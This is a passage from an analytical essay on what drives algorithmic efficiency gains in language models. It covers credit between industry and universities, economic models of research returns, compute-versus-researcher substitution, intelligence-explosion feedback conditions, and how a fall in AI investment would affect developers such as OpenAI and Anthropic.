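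Adding up the results in funders' own histories can overstate total progress, because several funders may claim the same result. NSF's *Impacts from Investments* includes the neural networks that learned to read handwritten numbers at Bell Labs, and describes the researchers as NSF-funded. But Bell Labs belonged to the telephone company AT&T, and Yann LeCun, who led much of the research, had joined after a year with Hinton in Toronto. An American agency, a company and Canadian funders could therefore each count this result in full.

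Supporters of public research also point to the "Tire-Tracks" diagram, which traces eight technologies, each worth over $1 billion, to their origins. According to the article with the doctorate figures, only one of the eight, relational databases, clearly began in industrial research. This is good evidence that public research often comes first in computing, but it doesn't show how much of the later improvement depended on that research, or whether language models follow the same pattern.

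### The case for industry's decisive role

The first argument for crediting industry is the size of its contribution. Google and DeepMind account for a large share of the progress up to 2023, even if earlier work on attention gets generous credit. Bahdanau and colleagues published their attention method openly, so any university group could have used it to design the Transformer over the next three years, but it was Google's researchers who did.

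Companies also supplied hardware needed to make old ideas work. AlexNet's design was similar to LeCun's networks from the 1990s, but it had 60 million adjustable weights, compared with 60,000 in a network he described in 1998. Training AlexNet required Nvidia's chips as well as ImageNet. Quanta Magazine (2025) credits language-processing research with helping to invent large language models, but adds that their explosive growth surprised many people in the field, who evidently had not foreseen what their field's inventions would do at scale.

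Industry's money mattered to different degrees in the two largest innovations. Repeating the experiments in the Transformer paper would cost about $90 today, according to the estimate given earlier from Barnett's catalogue. They cost more in 2017, but a well-equipped university group could have afforded them. Google's advantage probably came from its people, its engineering support and the freedom to try a new design on a product it cared about, rather than from the size of its computing budget.

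Chinchilla is the stronger example of research that needed company money. Its experiments used about 2,600 times as much compute as those for the Transformer. A university group would have struggled to pay for them and would have had less reason to run them, since it wasn't going to spend millions of dollars training a model that was the wrong size for its amount of training data.

Companies did this work with researchers whom universities had trained, using methods that universities had published. That is an argument for sharing the credit, but it doesn't show that universities would have produced the same results by themselves. Even strong advocates of public research see public and private research as serving different purposes. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the* (2025), a position paper in favour of federal funding, accepts that the government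 cannot and should not try to compete with private industry. It argues instead for a broad range of basic research, because nobody can predict where the next breakthrough will come from.

The evidence fits this division of labour fairly well up to about 2017, but less well for recent years, when companies have built more on each other's methods and universities have improved company designs. FlashAttention and direct preference optimization show that university groups can still produce methods that large developers want, though both are cheap to test compared with a new scaling law.

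### What secrecy hides

All of these calculations depend on publications, and leading companies have published much less about their methods since about 2022. Cottier and colleagues had to leave GPT-4, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 out of their list of ten models because there was too little public information about which innovations those models used. The list therefore lacked some of the most important models of the time.

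The missing methods could account for a large part of all progress. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction finds a gain of 3.53 orders of magnitude by 2023, where it ends. If efficiency has since grown 3x per year for three years, that adds another 1.43, or 29% of the new total. At Anson Ho's best guess of 10x per year, it adds 3 orders of magnitude, or 46%. This comparison is loose because his figure also covers data and post-training, but it suggests that the years we know least about may have contributed almost as much as the decade before them.

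This uncertainty weakens even the result most favourable to companies. At 10x per year, their share of the total under the final-author rule could be anywhere from 48% to 100%, depending on who made the recent improvements. The low end assumes that universities made all of them, which is implausible given how much companies now spend on experiments. Even so, the "at least 88%" figure covers only methods up to 2023, not the methods behind today's best models.

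Secrecy also distorts any list of recent innovations. DeepSeek publishes its methods in detail, so GRPO appears in the table, while an unpublished method at OpenAI or Anthropic would not, even if it were better. Universities publish almost everything, so their share of recent published work is larger than their share of progress. Unpublished methods may explain part of the efficiency gap between developers described earlier.

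But secrecy can also hide companies' use of public research. If a company quietly adopts an optimizer from a university paper and improves it, outsiders see neither the adoption nor the improvement. The same is true if the company hires the graduate student who invented the optimizer. A company's internal records could show where its methods came from, but it has little reason to release them. Competitors would learn which ideas had passed testing at full scale even from a list of the methods in a model, without the details that make them work.

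## Modelling how funding changes the rate of progress

Dividing up the credit for past innovations doesn't tell us how fast efficiency would improve on a different budget. For that we need an equation that relates research effort to progress. Economists mostly use one that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

g = c · I^a · A^(−b)

A is efficiency, defined as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given level of ability. Its continuous growth rate is g, so progress of 3x per year means g = ln 3, or about 1.10. I is research input, the amount of research that people and experiments contribute in a year, and c is a constant.

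The exponent a measures crowding among researchers. If a = 1, doubling the input doubles the rate of progress. If a = 0.5, doubling the input raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find. If b = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the rate of progress from the same input.

Suppose that research input grows at a steady rate n. More input pushes g up at the rate a·n, while harder ideas pull it down at the rate b·g. The two balance when

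g = (a/b) · n = r · n

If progress is faster than this, ideas become harder to find more quickly than input grows, so g falls, and if progress is slower, g rises. When a = 1, r is the exponent on cumulative research effort defined at the start. When a is below 1, we have to discount each year's effort for crowding before adding it up.

The long-run rate of progress therefore depends on how fast funding grows, not on its level. A one-off cut slows progress only temporarily, provided that funding then returns to its old growth rate, but slower growth in funding lowers the rate of progress permanently.

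### A freeze, a cut and slower growth

If a = b = 1 and efficiency has been tripling every year, research input must also have been tripling every year, since r = 1. If research input keeps tripling, efficiency rises 27-fold in three years.

If input stops growing instead, the rate of progress after t years is

g = 1.10/(1 + 1.10t)

Efficiency after t years is then 1 + 1.10t times its starting value, so it grows 4.3x in three years instead of 27x. The yearly pace of growth falls from 3x to 1.7x after one year and to 1.3x after three.

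The slowdown is this sharp because, when input triples every year, all past research adds up to only about 11 months of work at the current rate. The first year of flat funding more than doubles that total, but the second increases it by only about half and the third by about a third.

If research input halves and stays there, efficiency grows 2.6x over three years. If input halves and then resumes tripling every year, efficiency grows 14x over the same period. In the second case, annual growth immediately drops to 1.7x but recovers to 2.9x by the end of the third year. Efficiency stays at about half of what it would have been without the cut. This is a permanent delay of seven to eight months, because input takes that long to double and make up for the cut.

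Slower growth in research inputs reduces progress less than a cut at first, but more later. If input growth falls from 3x to 1.7x per year without a cut, the model gives 9.4x algorithmic progress over three years. Progress then settles at 1.7x per year, so it falls further behind each year than if inputs had kept growing at 3x.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of r, keeping a = 1 and starting each time from progress of 3x per year.

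| r | Yearly growth of input behind the 3x | Gain over three years if input stops growing | If input halves and stays there | If input halves, then resumes its old growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9x | 2.8x | 2.1x | 19x |
| 1 | 3x | 4.3x | 2.6x | 14x |
| 2 | 1.7x | 7.0x | 3.3x | 9.6x |

A freeze does the most damage when r is low, because the difficulty of finding new ideas then rises faster, whereas a one-off cut followed by renewed growth does the most damage when r is high. With r = 2, input was growing only 1.7x per year, so it needs 15 months to make up for the cut, compared with less than four months with r = 0.5.

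Knowing r isn't enough to predict the effect of a freeze. If a and b are both 0.5, r is still 1, but progress over a three-year freeze is 7.0x instead of 4.3x. This is a problem for forecasting, because r is easier to estimate than a and b separately.

Research input can also grow while funding is flat, if input prices fall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by subtracting growth in input prices from growth in spending. Compute has been getting about 1.3x cheaper per year, according to the figure used earlier. If a laboratory spent its whole budget on compute, flat funding would bring 6.0x progress over three years in the example with a = b = 1, and the pace would settle at 1.3x per year. Salaries can have the opposite effect. When a lot of money arrives at once, employers bid up the pay of the same few people, so research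 input grows by less than spending.

### Estimating the returns to research

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the naive method, because it is accurate only if both quantities have been growing steadily for long enough, and compares it with statistical fits of the full equation.

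The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Assuming a = 1, they put b at about 3.1 for the whole American economy, which makes r about 0.32. They measured A as total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. It grew 1.41% per year between 1948 and 2014, while research input grew 5.15% per year, so the naive method gives an r of about 0.27.

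Erdil and colleagues refitted these data and got a similar value, about 0.25, but they could not rule out that research input had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Both series rose so smoothly together that 66 years of data gave only about as much information for separating a from b as three independent observations would. These data are therefore weak evidence that research raises productivity, though we may have other good reasons to believe it.

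Software should be a closer guide to AI. The most detailed software data come from Stockfish, a free chess program, where research input is measured as the number of test runs developers completed per day. Efficiency grew 55% per year and testing 23%, so the naive estimate is 2.4. The full fit gives 0.83, with a at about 0.39. Near the long-run rate, the gap between actual and long-run progress would then close by only about 9% a year, so eleven years of data are too few for the naive method.

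| Field | Measure of research input | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | Researchers | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if research has a positive effect |
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 (90%) |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 (90%) |
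| SAT solvers, which test whether logical conditions can all hold at once | Authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 (90%) |

Erdil and colleagues had only one efficiency growth figure for each of the last four fields, so those results depend heavily on their starting assumptions. The results also depend on who counts as a researcher. In a young field, the number of people working on the leading projects can grow much faster than the number publishing on the subject, and using the faster-growing measure gives a lower r.

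Progress also affects funding. If investors put more into a field because it looks promising, growth in input and efficiency will be correlated even where the extra money achieves little. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changed funding for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable for Stockfish and found none that they trusted.

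For language models, Cunningham and colleagues use the naive method. They weight the growth of each research input by its share of spending. They put the growth of both researchers and experiment compute at about 3x per year, so the unknown shares don't affect the result. They combine this with the older estimate that efficiency also grows 3x per year, which gives r = 1.

Anson Ho argues in his review for Epoch AI that estimates of r based on progress of 3x a year are too low, since his best guess is now 10x. He expects the correction to raise r "several-fold". However, the naive formula uses the logarithms of these growth factors, so moving from 3x to 10x only about doubles r, from 1 to 2.1. His 80% range of 2x to 50x a year corresponds to values of r from 0.6 to 3.6. He also suspects that progress has sped up recently, in which case we can't safely divide today's rate of progress by the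 input growth of earlier years.

The growth of research input is also uncertain. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing 4x per year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so research input may have grown faster or slower. If research input grew 4x per year, r would be 0.8 with efficiency growing 3x per year and 1.7 with efficiency growing 10x. A planner should therefore use the whole table of outcomes above, not only the row for r = 1.

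### Researchers and experiment compute

So far, research input has been a single quantity. In practice a laboratory combines researchers (L) with experiment compute (K), and economists often describe the combination with a constant-elasticity formula:

I = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so careful researchers might, for example, get by with fewer and smaller experiments. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra researchers soon run out of compute to test their ideas. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

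The next table shows how much this matters, giving both inputs equal weight and measuring research input relative to its starting value.

| Change | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the researchers, same compute | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 100 times the researchers, same compute | 35 | 10 | 1 |
| Half the compute, same researchers | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Over the long run, total research input grows at the rate of its faster-growing component if the two components are substitutes, and at the rate of the slower-growing one if they are complements. A funder who pays only for salaries could therefore achieve a lot or almost nothing, depending on which is the case.

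The values at the two ends of the table are close to the two estimates that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got from the same data. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations in all, each covering one company in one year. If companies keep their research costs as low as possible, the formula implies

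ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where w is a researcher's pay and p is the price of compute. The more a company shifts towards compute as compute becomes relatively cheaper, the higher σ is. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, so the estimate of σ is 2.58.

This version treats a FLOP of experiments as equally useful regardless of the size of the models a company is trying to improve. But an experiment that would have been informative for GPT-2 may tell researchers little about a model thousands of times larger. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its experiment compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The formula does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable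 from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments cannot replace each other at all.

The two results differ because the price of a FLOP fell, while leading models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near the frontier rose, even relative to researchers' pay. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments. Given the falling price per FLOP, this means that experiments were replacing other inputs, but given the rising price per experiment, it means that companies probably couldn't do without them.

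The second version fits better with developers' reports of small experiments giving misleading results, but its estimate is very fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company and in every year. This assumption makes the number of experiments near the frontier constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which probably explains much of the close fit. They warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed much over time.

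The one-third ratio comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. It appears to be the split described earlier, in which most of the "training compute" also went to experiments. An error in the ratio would matter little if it were the same factor every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was. The companies' headcounts also include staff who do no research.

Better evidence would have to come from the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

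### If gains depend on the size of training runs

The equation also treats every efficiency gain as a result of research, including the scale-dependent gains described earlier. Those gains would stop growing if training runs stopped getting larger, no matter how many researchers a laboratory employed.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is an AI system's capability and T is its training compute. Better algorithms raise A, which increases capability only while A is smaller than T. If T stops growing, capability cannot exceed T², however much further research raises A.

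The true effect is probably weaker. Forethought considers the possibility that progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, which would also halve r. Suppose this is right and efficiency is growing 3x per year while research input triples. Research then accounts for 1.7x per year and larger training runs for the other 1.7x. Over three years, instead of 27x, we would get:

- 5.2x if training compute stops growing but research input continues to triple;
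- about 11x if research input stops growing but training compute keeps its old growth;
- 2.1x if both stop growing.

In this example, freezing the size of training runs slows progress more than freezing research does. The earlier figure of 4.3x for a research freeze is too pessimistic if training runs keep growing and too optimistic if they don't.

The adjustment roughly cancels Anson Ho's other correction. Raising the estimate of progress from 3x to 10x per year moves r from 1 to 2.1, and attributing half of the progress to larger training runs brings r back to about 1. Both numbers are very uncertain and they cancel by coincidence, so this is no reason for more confidence in r = 1.

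Researchers might also adapt. Laboratories have had little reason to look for algorithms that work best at a fixed size, because they expected each training run to be bigger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lasting limit on compute would shift research towards methods that make better use of small runs, as already happens to some extent in universities. Gains from better data may also depend less on scale. Better practice environments, for example, could improve a model without a larger training run, though nobody has measured by how much.

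### If AI does the research

With human researchers, better algorithms don't directly increase research input. With AI researchers they can, because a more efficient system lets a laboratory run more copies on the same chips. To see the effect, suppose that AI replaces human researchers completely, that compute for experiments is never in short supply, and that the number of copies rises in proportion to A. With the stock of chips fixed, the equation becomes

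g = constant · A^(a−b)

If r = 1, a and b cancel, and efficiency continues to grow 3x per year with no growth in chips. It then grows 27x in three years, compared with 4.3x under a freeze with human researchers. If r = 0.5, progress still slows, but efficiency grows 4.3x in three years, compared with 2.8x with human researchers. If r = 2, each gain speeds up the next, and efficiency becomes infinite after about 22 months. That can't happen, so the equation must fail before then, but it still implies a period of very fast acceleration. Forecasters call this runaway process a software intelligence explosion.

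The example assumes that the cost of running AI falls as fast as the cost of training it, which need not be true. It also ignores experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu show that if researchers and compute are complements, runaway progress on fixed hardware is possible only if b is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as efficiency improves, which they consider fairly implausible. At σ = 1, runaway progress requires a times the weight on labour to exceed b, so with equal weights r would have to be above 2.

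In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better technology both increases the amount of AI research done per unit of compute and shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so the remaining human work can hold back the rest. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which may be the stronger constraint.

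### Does the feedback sustain itself?

Full automation isn't necessary for feedback. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for progress that accelerates without any growth in outside inputs:

r × (response of research input to AI capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 2.7-fold increase in effective compute has raised the index by about 6.5 points, so they use 6.5 for the last term. With r = 1, the middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would therefore have to make a laboratory's research about 15% more productive.

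Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Mythos Preview, and a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even a correct figure would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because staff time is only one input.

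They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. This seems reasonable, but it depends on r = 1. If efficiency grows 10x per year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so 9% would exceed it. Halving r to allow for larger training runs would restore the original threshold.

The 9% is also an average since early 2025, so the current figure may be higher. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold, the gain in Anthropic's later staff survey, would exceed 15% per point if the models improved by fewer than about seven points between the two estimates. But staff estimates are too unreliable to settle this.

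Revenue creates a second feedback loop. Better models bring in more money, which companies can spend on training, data and experiments. If AI does research, they can also spend it directly on research labour. Hiring is slow and competition for experienced people drives up their pay, whereas a company with enough chips can start more agents the same day. This has already begun at OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, though nobody outside the company knows what the starting share was.

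Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these feedbacks add up, so revenue could raise the total above 1 even if AI's direct contribution to research were too small to do so alone. They do not estimate the total, which would require knowing how much extra revenue a given improvement in AI produces. They also note that laboratories still depend largely on investors for funding. For now, much of the revenue feedback therefore depends on what investors expect future models to earn.

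### How much AI labour can research absorb?

Spending on research by AI agents may have quickly diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each additional 1% of speed, and their returns diminished less. The agents' results come from a single run, and better agents or a different task could change them.

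One explanation is that agents pick the easy improvements and leave the rest. Another is that AI may improve only some parts of training. Suppose two processes each use half of a training run's compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. The run then becomes only about twice as efficient, and further progress has to come from the other process. Research would speed up for a while and then slow down again, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

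In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) raises a more basic objection to the equation. Even when *a* is below 1, the equation implies that enough researchers could produce any rate of progress, which he considers implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they can't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test improvements in sequence.

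AI research has the same problem. Many steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a lab run more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. Researchers also have to divide the work, learn from each other's results and combine them. Copies of one AI system can share code and experiment logs without each needing years of training, but they also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

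He therefore proposes that effective research input is limited by whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for using that effort in parallel, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. If this technology improves as fast as research effort grows, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly but still faster than efficiency, progress accelerates, though later than the standard equation implies. If it improves only fast enough to support steady growth, automation could raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

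We can't determine from past data which case applies, because the supply of researchers was usually the tighter limit. An estimate of r from years when laboratories employed hundreds or thousands of people may therefore be a poor guide to what millions of AI researchers would achieve. If r is below 1, progress on fixed inputs slows down in Trammell's model as well. If r is above 1, the outcome also depends on how well the work can be divided.

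Trammell suggests measuring how much research labour a laboratory can usefully buy at once by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as speeding up NanoGPT, for a fixed time. The limit would be the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that limit rises.

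## What a fall in private investment would do

If investors lost interest in AI, research spending would fall later than investment and by a different amount at each company. Google and Meta pay for AI research mainly out of advertising profits, and Anthropic's sales now roughly cover its costs. OpenAI still loses about a dollar for every dollar it earns, so it depends on investors the most.

### How exposed the leading developers are

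OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $7.5 billion on serving customers, according to Jacobs. The remaining $5.6 billion would have covered less than a third of its research and development, even if it had spent nothing on marketing. Its sales and costs have both grown quickly since. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites press reports that its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third.

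Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second (*Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering*, 2026). The loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, 2026). Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

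| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion (press reports of an investor presentation) | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) | $0.57 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $50 billion, end of November (unnamed sources) | $81 billion, end of October |
| Reserves | Over $130 billion, end of September | About $230 billion, after its November share sale |
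| Computing commitments | About $750 billion by the end of the decade | About $900 billion, much of it due as late as 2045 |

Anthropic could keep going for a long time without new investors. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027. Its reserves would cover more than three years of payments at that rate, even with no revenue. But its bills will grow, and Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver all the capacity. Anthropic has indicated that it probably won't sell more shares for the foreseeable future, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), so it is counting on sales and borrowing to pay these bills.

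OpenAI's financial position depends on meeting a sales forecast. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The 2027 forecast assumes that revenue triples to $105 billion. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, cites unnamed sources who said that annualised revenue barely moved between September and November and was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. Reuters said in *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* that it could not immediately verify this.

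If OpenAI earned $50 billion in 2027 and spent as much as planned, it would use up about $95 billion in cash instead of $40 billion, and its reserves would last less than a year and a half. In practice it would save some money by serving fewer customers, and it would probably cut its spending plans, which have been growing. OpenAI raised its target for compute spending by more than 40% between February and July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Much of any cut would have to come from research. In February, OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, and training accounted for nearly $440 billion of that, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026).

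Google and Meta are much less exposed. For 2025, Google's parent Alphabet reported about $165 billion of cash from operations and about $91 billion of capital expenditure. Meta reported about $116 billion and $72 billion. These figures cover each company's whole business, so they don't show how much it spends on AI research. Both companies have increased their spending on data centres since then, and a fall in advertising revenue would reduce the cash available for it.

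Companies with plenty of cash could still lose computing capacity if their suppliers ran short of money. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some suppliers depend on outside financing, and that without it they might deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all. The companies' finances are also linked. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A loss of confidence could therefore spread quickly. There are already some signs of nervousness. OpenAI recently cut the size of a funding round, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported in November that the Nasdaq share index had fallen more than 11% since early October. Yet investors wanted several times as many Anthropic shares as were on sale.

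### What developers would cut first

Companies under pressure tend to cut spending that they can end quickly and won't miss that year. An AI developer would probably cut data first. The contracts for training environments described earlier often run for a quarter at a time, so a company can end them within months, and the damage would appear only in later models.

Computing is a much bigger expense but harder to cut. Anthropic can't leave its main contracts with Broadcom, Google and Amazon unless the supplier defaults or seriously breaches the contract. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion in commitments either could not be canceled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. The main exception is a contract with SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion,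 which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

Experiments could still shrink quickly, because a developer can use the same chips to serve paying customers. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and says that customers want more than it can supply. Each chip it moves from experiments to customers brings in money immediately, while dropping an experiment doesn't reduce revenue until the next model is worse than it could have been. Long-shot ideas would probably be cut first, since they are the hardest to justify financially.

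If investors left because customers were leaving too, experiment compute might instead rise for a while. The developer would still have to pay for chips that nobody was renting, so its researchers could use them at almost no extra cost until the company ran out of money or renegotiated its contracts.

Final training runs are a poor target for quick savings, because they accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024 and they produce the models it sells. They would shrink later, after labs ordered fewer new chips. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if it ordered less in December 2026, it would have fewer chips in the first half of 2028.

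Smaller training runs would slow progress in two ways. Mertens and colleagues expect frontier progress to slow significantly if compute stops growing at its historical rate, because progress would have to rely more on better methods. Those methods would also improve models less, since scale-dependent innovations produce smaller gains in smaller runs.

If private investment fell, experienced researchers would probably be among the last employees AI companies laid off. Compute and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to Reuters, and the rest covered far more than research salaries. Laying off a researcher therefore saves relatively little, and a competitor may gain their knowledge, so a hiring freeze is more likely. Falling share prices would also reduce the value of the shares and options employees receive as part of their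 pay, and some would resign.

### How much would slower growth delay AI?

The most direct forecast comes from Whitfill and colleagues, who estimated how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. Their rule is

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

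so if compute grows half as fast, in logarithmic terms, the horizon does too.

The rule follows from a version of the production equation in which experiment compute is the only research input. Less compute means smaller training runs and fewer experiments, and having fewer experiments slows the improvement of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimated past growth rates from OpenAI's models and spending between 2018 and 2025. For the future, they used OpenAI's spending plans, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those plans, growth slows from about 2028.

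Under those plans, AI systems would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend implies. Easier milestones would be delayed less because AI reaches more of them before the slowdown starts. For example, 50% reliability on week-long tasks would come only two years late.

Several assumptions produce these dates:

- Researchers, human or AI, cannot make up for missing compute, which rules out a software intelligence explosion.
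- Experiment compute and training compute grow at the same rate.
- The horizon rises by the same proportion each time effective compute doubles.
- Algorithmic progress adjusts to a new growth rate immediately.

The first assumption makes little difference if the only alternative is human researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues included staff in their model, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference could be much larger if AI systems did the research.

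They tested the third assumption on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but use the same methods. It held fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the largest models gained somewhat less. When they allowed for these diminishing returns, as estimated from the two families, the forecast delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

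Recent data fit the rule less well. The rule depends on the horizon and compute both growing steadily, and the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. But METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The horizon was growing more than twice as fast as before, and there is no sign that compute growth had sped up as much. Something else must have contributed, perhaps reasoning training or AI assistance with research. OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since September 2025. The forecast is therefore better evidence that slower compute growth would cause long delays than that any particular milestone will arrive in 2033.

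*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicted a milder effect, in which limits on compute would slow progress somewhat but developers would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. They could do so if chips or electricity ran short while money remained plentiful, but if investment fell, they would have less money for algorithms too.

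### Past downturns

Research at young technology companies has followed the supply of investors' money quite closely. In *Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009), Brown, Fazzari and Petersen studied American high-tech companies during the 1990s boom and the collapse of internet shares. Privately funded industrial research rose from about 1.4% of GDP in 1994 to 1.9% in 2000, then fell to about 1.7%. They found that share sales and cash flow strongly affected research spending at young companies, but found no significant effect at mature ones. In this respect, OpenAI resembles the young companies and Google the mature ones.

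Companies' research spending fell by only about a tenth after 2000, partly because they drew on their savings. Brown and Petersen found in *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing* (2011) that companies likely to have trouble raising money used cash reserves to reduce the swings in their research spending by about 75% between 1998 and 2002. OpenAI and Anthropic also have large reserves, but they have promised their suppliers several times as much as they hold, which few companies had done in 2000.

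Recessions also seem to affect what kind of research companies do. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined four decades of American patents. In recessions, companies with venture capital produced patents that were less cited, less original and less closely related to basic science. The effect was strongest among start-ups whose investors specialise in early funding, which also falls most in recessions.

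This fits the guess that AI developers would drop long-shot ideas first. It also suggests that a downturn could hurt future competitors more than today's leaders. Anthropic was a start-up in 2021, and if its first investors had stayed away, nobody would have noticed the loss for years. But patents are a poor measure of AI progress because developers publish their methods or keep them secret rather than patent them. Also, none of these studies measured efficiency.

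The internet boom also left behind optical fibre that stayed useful for decades, so later companies benefited from spending that had ruined the original investors. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so an AI bust would leave cheap computing only for a while, though published methods would remain available permanently.

### Does scarcity make researchers more efficient?

Some people expect algorithms to improve when money is short, because researchers who can't buy more compute have to use what they have more efficiently. DeepSeek is the usual example. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek's engineers reorganised the training process so that the slow connections delayed it less, and did many of the calculations at lower precision. The final run cost about $5.6 million, and the model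 was competitive with American ones that had cost far more.

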